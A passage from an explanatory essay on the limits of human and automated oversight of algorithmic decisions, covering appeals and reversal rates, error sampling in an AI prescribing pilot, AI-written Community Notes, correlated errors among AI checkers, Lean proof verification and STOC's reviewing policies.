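10. Reviewers know what to do.
11. They are able to do it.
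12. Their intentions suit the role.

Human oversight can fail for several reasons at once. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. Giving advisers better explanations would have done little to stop managers from restricting overrides.

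The Supervisor illustrates each assumption with a failure. These failures show that the assumptions can be false, but not how often they are. Some of the assumptions hold in some places. For example, Swedish radiologists and their software worked well together.

### What is lost without a reviewer

Neither Green nor the Supervisor wants institutions simply to remove the reviewer. One reason to keep her is that people may be better at judging unusual cases. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes this hope and also points to cases in which operators caught a system's errors. If nobody has the power to make exceptions, a family that the rules don't fit has to wait for an appeal.

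The other reason is responsibility. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if she can change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, controls her own actions and intends to reduce the risk. The first three together make her morally responsible. This is also an argument against token reviewers. The caseworker with only four minutes to approve a note doesn't know enough to be responsible for the error, even though she signed the note.

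An office can save its reviewers' time by sending them only the uncertain cases. In one method that Sterz and colleagues describe, the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set contains only one answer, the system uses it, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, people whose choices were restricted in this way decided more accurately. But no reviewer sees the cases in which the system produces a single, wrong answer. The 95% is also an average over all cases, so the probability may be lower for unusual families.

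### Appeals and the errors nobody contests

Appeals use what the affected person knows, and Mr Hale knows who lives in his house better than any auditor does. But they depend on the person harmed to act. Green points out that many people lack the means or knowledge to request a review, and that the harm may already have happened by the time they get one.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, makes appeals unusually visible. Larger platforms must tell users why they removed a post and let them complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, so platforms can't leave them entirely to software. Platforms must also publish how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed, from which anyone can calculate a

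reversal rate = decisions reversed ÷ decisions appealed.

A high reversal rate shows that many of the contested decisions were wrong, but it is weak evidence about decisions nobody appealed. Suppose two platforms each receive 1,000 appeals and reverse 600 of the decisions, a rate of 60%. The first wrongly removed 800 posts in total, so appeals corrected 75% of its errors. The second wrongly removed 60,000, so appeals corrected 1%.

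The reversal rate depends heavily on who appeals. If appealing is difficult, perhaps only people with strong cases will try, and even an accurate system will have a high reversal rate. If appealing takes one click, many hopeless appeals will lower the rate. Reviewers also affect the rate, because they will confirm an error if they apply the same mistaken rule as the system.

Uncontested errors also differ in kind from contested ones, because nobody appeals a mistake in their own favour and people can't appeal one they don't know about. A platform has to notify the user whose post it removes, but no one told Mr Hale about the line in his file. He could contest only the cut in his rent support, which came later.

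To estimate the errors that appeals miss, an institution can re-examine a random sample of decisions that nobody contested. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions, receives 1,000 appeals and reverses 600. Its auditors check 500 of the other 99,000 decisions and find 10 errors, or 2%. That implies about 1,980 uncontested errors, so appeals corrected only about 23% of the total. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 950 to 3,600 uncontested errors, but it is far more informative than the reversal rate, which covers only appealed decisions.

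### What a clean sample can show

Since October 2026, a pilot in Utah has allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm a mistake could do.

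Suppose the physician finds no errors. To calculate what this would show, assume that each patient provides one independent case and that the physician checks it perfectly. If the true error rate is p, the probability of finding no errors among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This gives about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. Even after 500 patients with no errors, there could still be 60 wrong prescriptions among the next 10,000.

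The assumptions are optimistic. If the physician notices only 60% of errors, the bounds rise to about 5% and 1%. The bounds are also much weaker for small groups. If 25 of the 500 patients have a rare skin condition and the physician finds no errors among them, their error rate could still be as high as 11%. If the system makes a dangerous mistake once in 2,000 patients, there is a 78% chance that it won't make one in the first 500.

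Small weekly samples can reveal changes in the error rate, but only slowly. If the physician checks 20 cases a week and a software update raises the error rate from 0.5% to 2%, the chance of seeing any error in a given week is about one in three, and a single error wouldn't show that the rate had changed.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch says that reviewing only a sample does not protect people outside it. The Supervisor recommends representative samples, with more checking where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Some of the sample should still be random, to avoid the feedback loop seen in predictive policing.

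The Supervisor also wants outside auditors to examine how much reviewers depend on the system. One audit found that Spanish police officers agreed with a domestic violence risk tool in 95% of cases. An agreement rate is as hard to interpret as an override rate. The officers may have been rubber-stamping the tool's assessments, but a perfect reviewer would also agree 95% of the time with a tool that was right 95% of the time.

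### Community Notes

On the social network X, volunteers do the checking. Through a programme called Community Notes, they propose short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. In simplified form, the algorithm explains each rating as

rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

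A note's helpfulness score rises when both political sides like it but stays low when only one does, because the last term accounts for good ratings that come from only one side.

Community Notes that people across political lines agree on seem to be accurate on at least one subject, though such agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 97% of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines were rated entirely accurate.

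The main weakness is delay. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X publicly showed a note on only 17% of them, though some of the others may not have deserved one. The researchers compared each post that got a public note with a weighted average of posts that had spread similarly but never got one. After a note appeared, the post gained 46% fewer reposts than expected, but over its whole life the reduction was only 12%. These figures imply that about three quarters of the expected reposts happened before the note arrived.

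Other studies have found conflicting effects. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes one team that first found a 61% reduction in the spread of misleading posts and later found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Delay could explain part of the conflict, since a note that appears late can sharply slow a post's spread from then on but make little difference to its total reach.

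### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, but only people rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this division of labour. By September 2026, the number of notes rated helpful each day had risen by 86%, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on the programme at SpaceXAI. In June 2026, the company's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes rated helpful, while its notes received only 22% of all ratings. Among posts with a note rated helpful, 42% had no note proposed by a human and 30% had none proposed by an AI.

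AI notes can do well with raters and still be shown less often than human notes because they arrive late. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, on the right and in the centre all preferred the AI notes on average, but X showed 13% of them, compared with 18% of the human notes. At the time, AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the human note usually came first and collected more ratings. This put the AI notes at a disadvantage because the algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. SpaceXAI's writer now looks at posts much earlier. In June, when it and someone else both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time.

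These results measure what raters like. SpaceXAI trains its writer on notes that people found helpful, and the writer withdraws notes that get poor early ratings. This saves volunteers time, but the writer may learn their mistakes, as any model trained on reviewers' corrections can. Note writing is also concentrated in a few accounts. In R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, Purnell (2026) counted 27 enrolled AI accounts, and Indicator, an online publication, reported that eight bots wrote half of the notes.

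Having people and AI revise a note together has worked less well so far. In February 2026, X introduced notes that an AI drafts and then rewrites in response to volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the revisions made the notes more helpful, especially when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. Yet only 1.8% of these notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. This may be partly because they covered harder posts, since 76.5% of the posts had no other kind of note. They also had a median of five raters, compared with 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human notes, and most people who rated the first version never returned to rate the second.

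The method suits public claims that strangers can look up. Even with plenty of volunteer raters, a welfare office can't publish Mr Hale's file and ask them whether his daughter lives with him.

### AI systems that check each other

When human checkers are scarce, a second AI model can check the first, but this works only to the extent that the two fail on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

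Suppose a model gets 200 of 10,000 four-choice questions wrong, and a second model with 90% accuracy checks its answers. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's and it picks wrong answers at random, it will confirm about seven of the 200 errors (200 × 10% × 1/3). But if the same questions are hard for both, the second model might get 100 of those 200 wrong and confirm 60 errors by choosing the same wrong answer as the first. Its overall accuracy could be 90% in both cases, so an office can't choose a good checker by accuracy alone.

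Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted errors they would have made too. They underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers wrong on questions they would have answered incorrectly.

Adding more models brings less than the number suggests. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites research with the title *Nine judges, two effective votes*. A standard formula shows how that can happen. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, then for the purpose of averaging their scores they are worth

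effective votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r].

Nine judges provide only as much information as two independent judges if the correlation between their errors (r) is about 0.44. The three-model signal that helped physicians in the nudge trial has the same limitation.

Some errors are common to nearly every model. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested on more than 12,000 questions failed the same 160. If the models' errors had been independent, there would have been almost no questions that all of them failed. A few of the 160 may have had faulty answer keys, in which case the models were right.

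Shared errors also make it less useful for people to try elsewhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently and at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the gap is unfair. But a suitable applicant whom one model underrates has less chance of a better result from the next.

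The models in these studies are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may still be as similar from one model to another. In Kim's data, when the more accurate models were wrong, they more often gave the same wrong answer.

A checker is less likely to repeat the original system's errors if it uses different evidence. A program that looks up a citation in a database, for example, doesn't rely on the language model that wrote the citation. In Mr Hale's office, a second model that saw only the finished note would have nothing to check the line about his daughter against. If the office gave it the recording and required it to quote the words that support each line, it would find for that line only that she had stayed in March.

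### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, an automated check can go further. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results. The proofs are in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

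A Lean proof starts with a precise statement of the theorem. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof, accepting each step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms and what has already been proved. If any step is invalid, the kernel rejects the whole proof. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the argument or how convincing it sounds, so the check isn't subject to automation bias. It also doesn't rely on a second language model, which might repeat the writer's mistakes.

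People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, and judge what follows from it. The most striking of the four papers describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. Lean could establish that the proof was correct, but a panel of cryptographers had to work out whether anyone's data were at risk. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. People could therefore concentrate on a few statements and their consequences instead of checking thousands of steps by eye.

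Very little of a welfare office's work can be checked this way. Software can verify that an official applied the rent formula correctly, but it cannot deduce from axioms who lives with Mr Hale. The housing agency's calculation and Robodebt's division would both have passed such a check.

### When there is too much to review

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has had to ration its reviewers' attention. Its previous two editions each drew about 800 submissions, but in November 2026 its public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665. If the same reviewers worked the same hours, each paper would get about half as much time.

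The program committee explains its response in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). It says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the new experimental rules, authors may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and name their authors, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

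The video moves some of the effort back to the authors and should discourage people from submitting work they can't explain. It can't establish that a proof is right, because an author may understand a wrong proof and sincerely believe it. The cap limits the most prolific authors but not the total, which doubled anyway. Publishing the names may be more effective, since researchers care what their colleagues think of them.

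To conserve its raters' attention, X instead limits each AI writer's submissions according to its track record. A writer's score is the share of its recent notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Unlike STOC's cap, which treats careful and careless authors alike, X's quota gives writers a reason to hold back their weaker drafts. Although a welfare office can't limit how many people need help, it could limit how many AI drafts reach each caseworker in a day, and lower that number whenever a random audit finds more errors.
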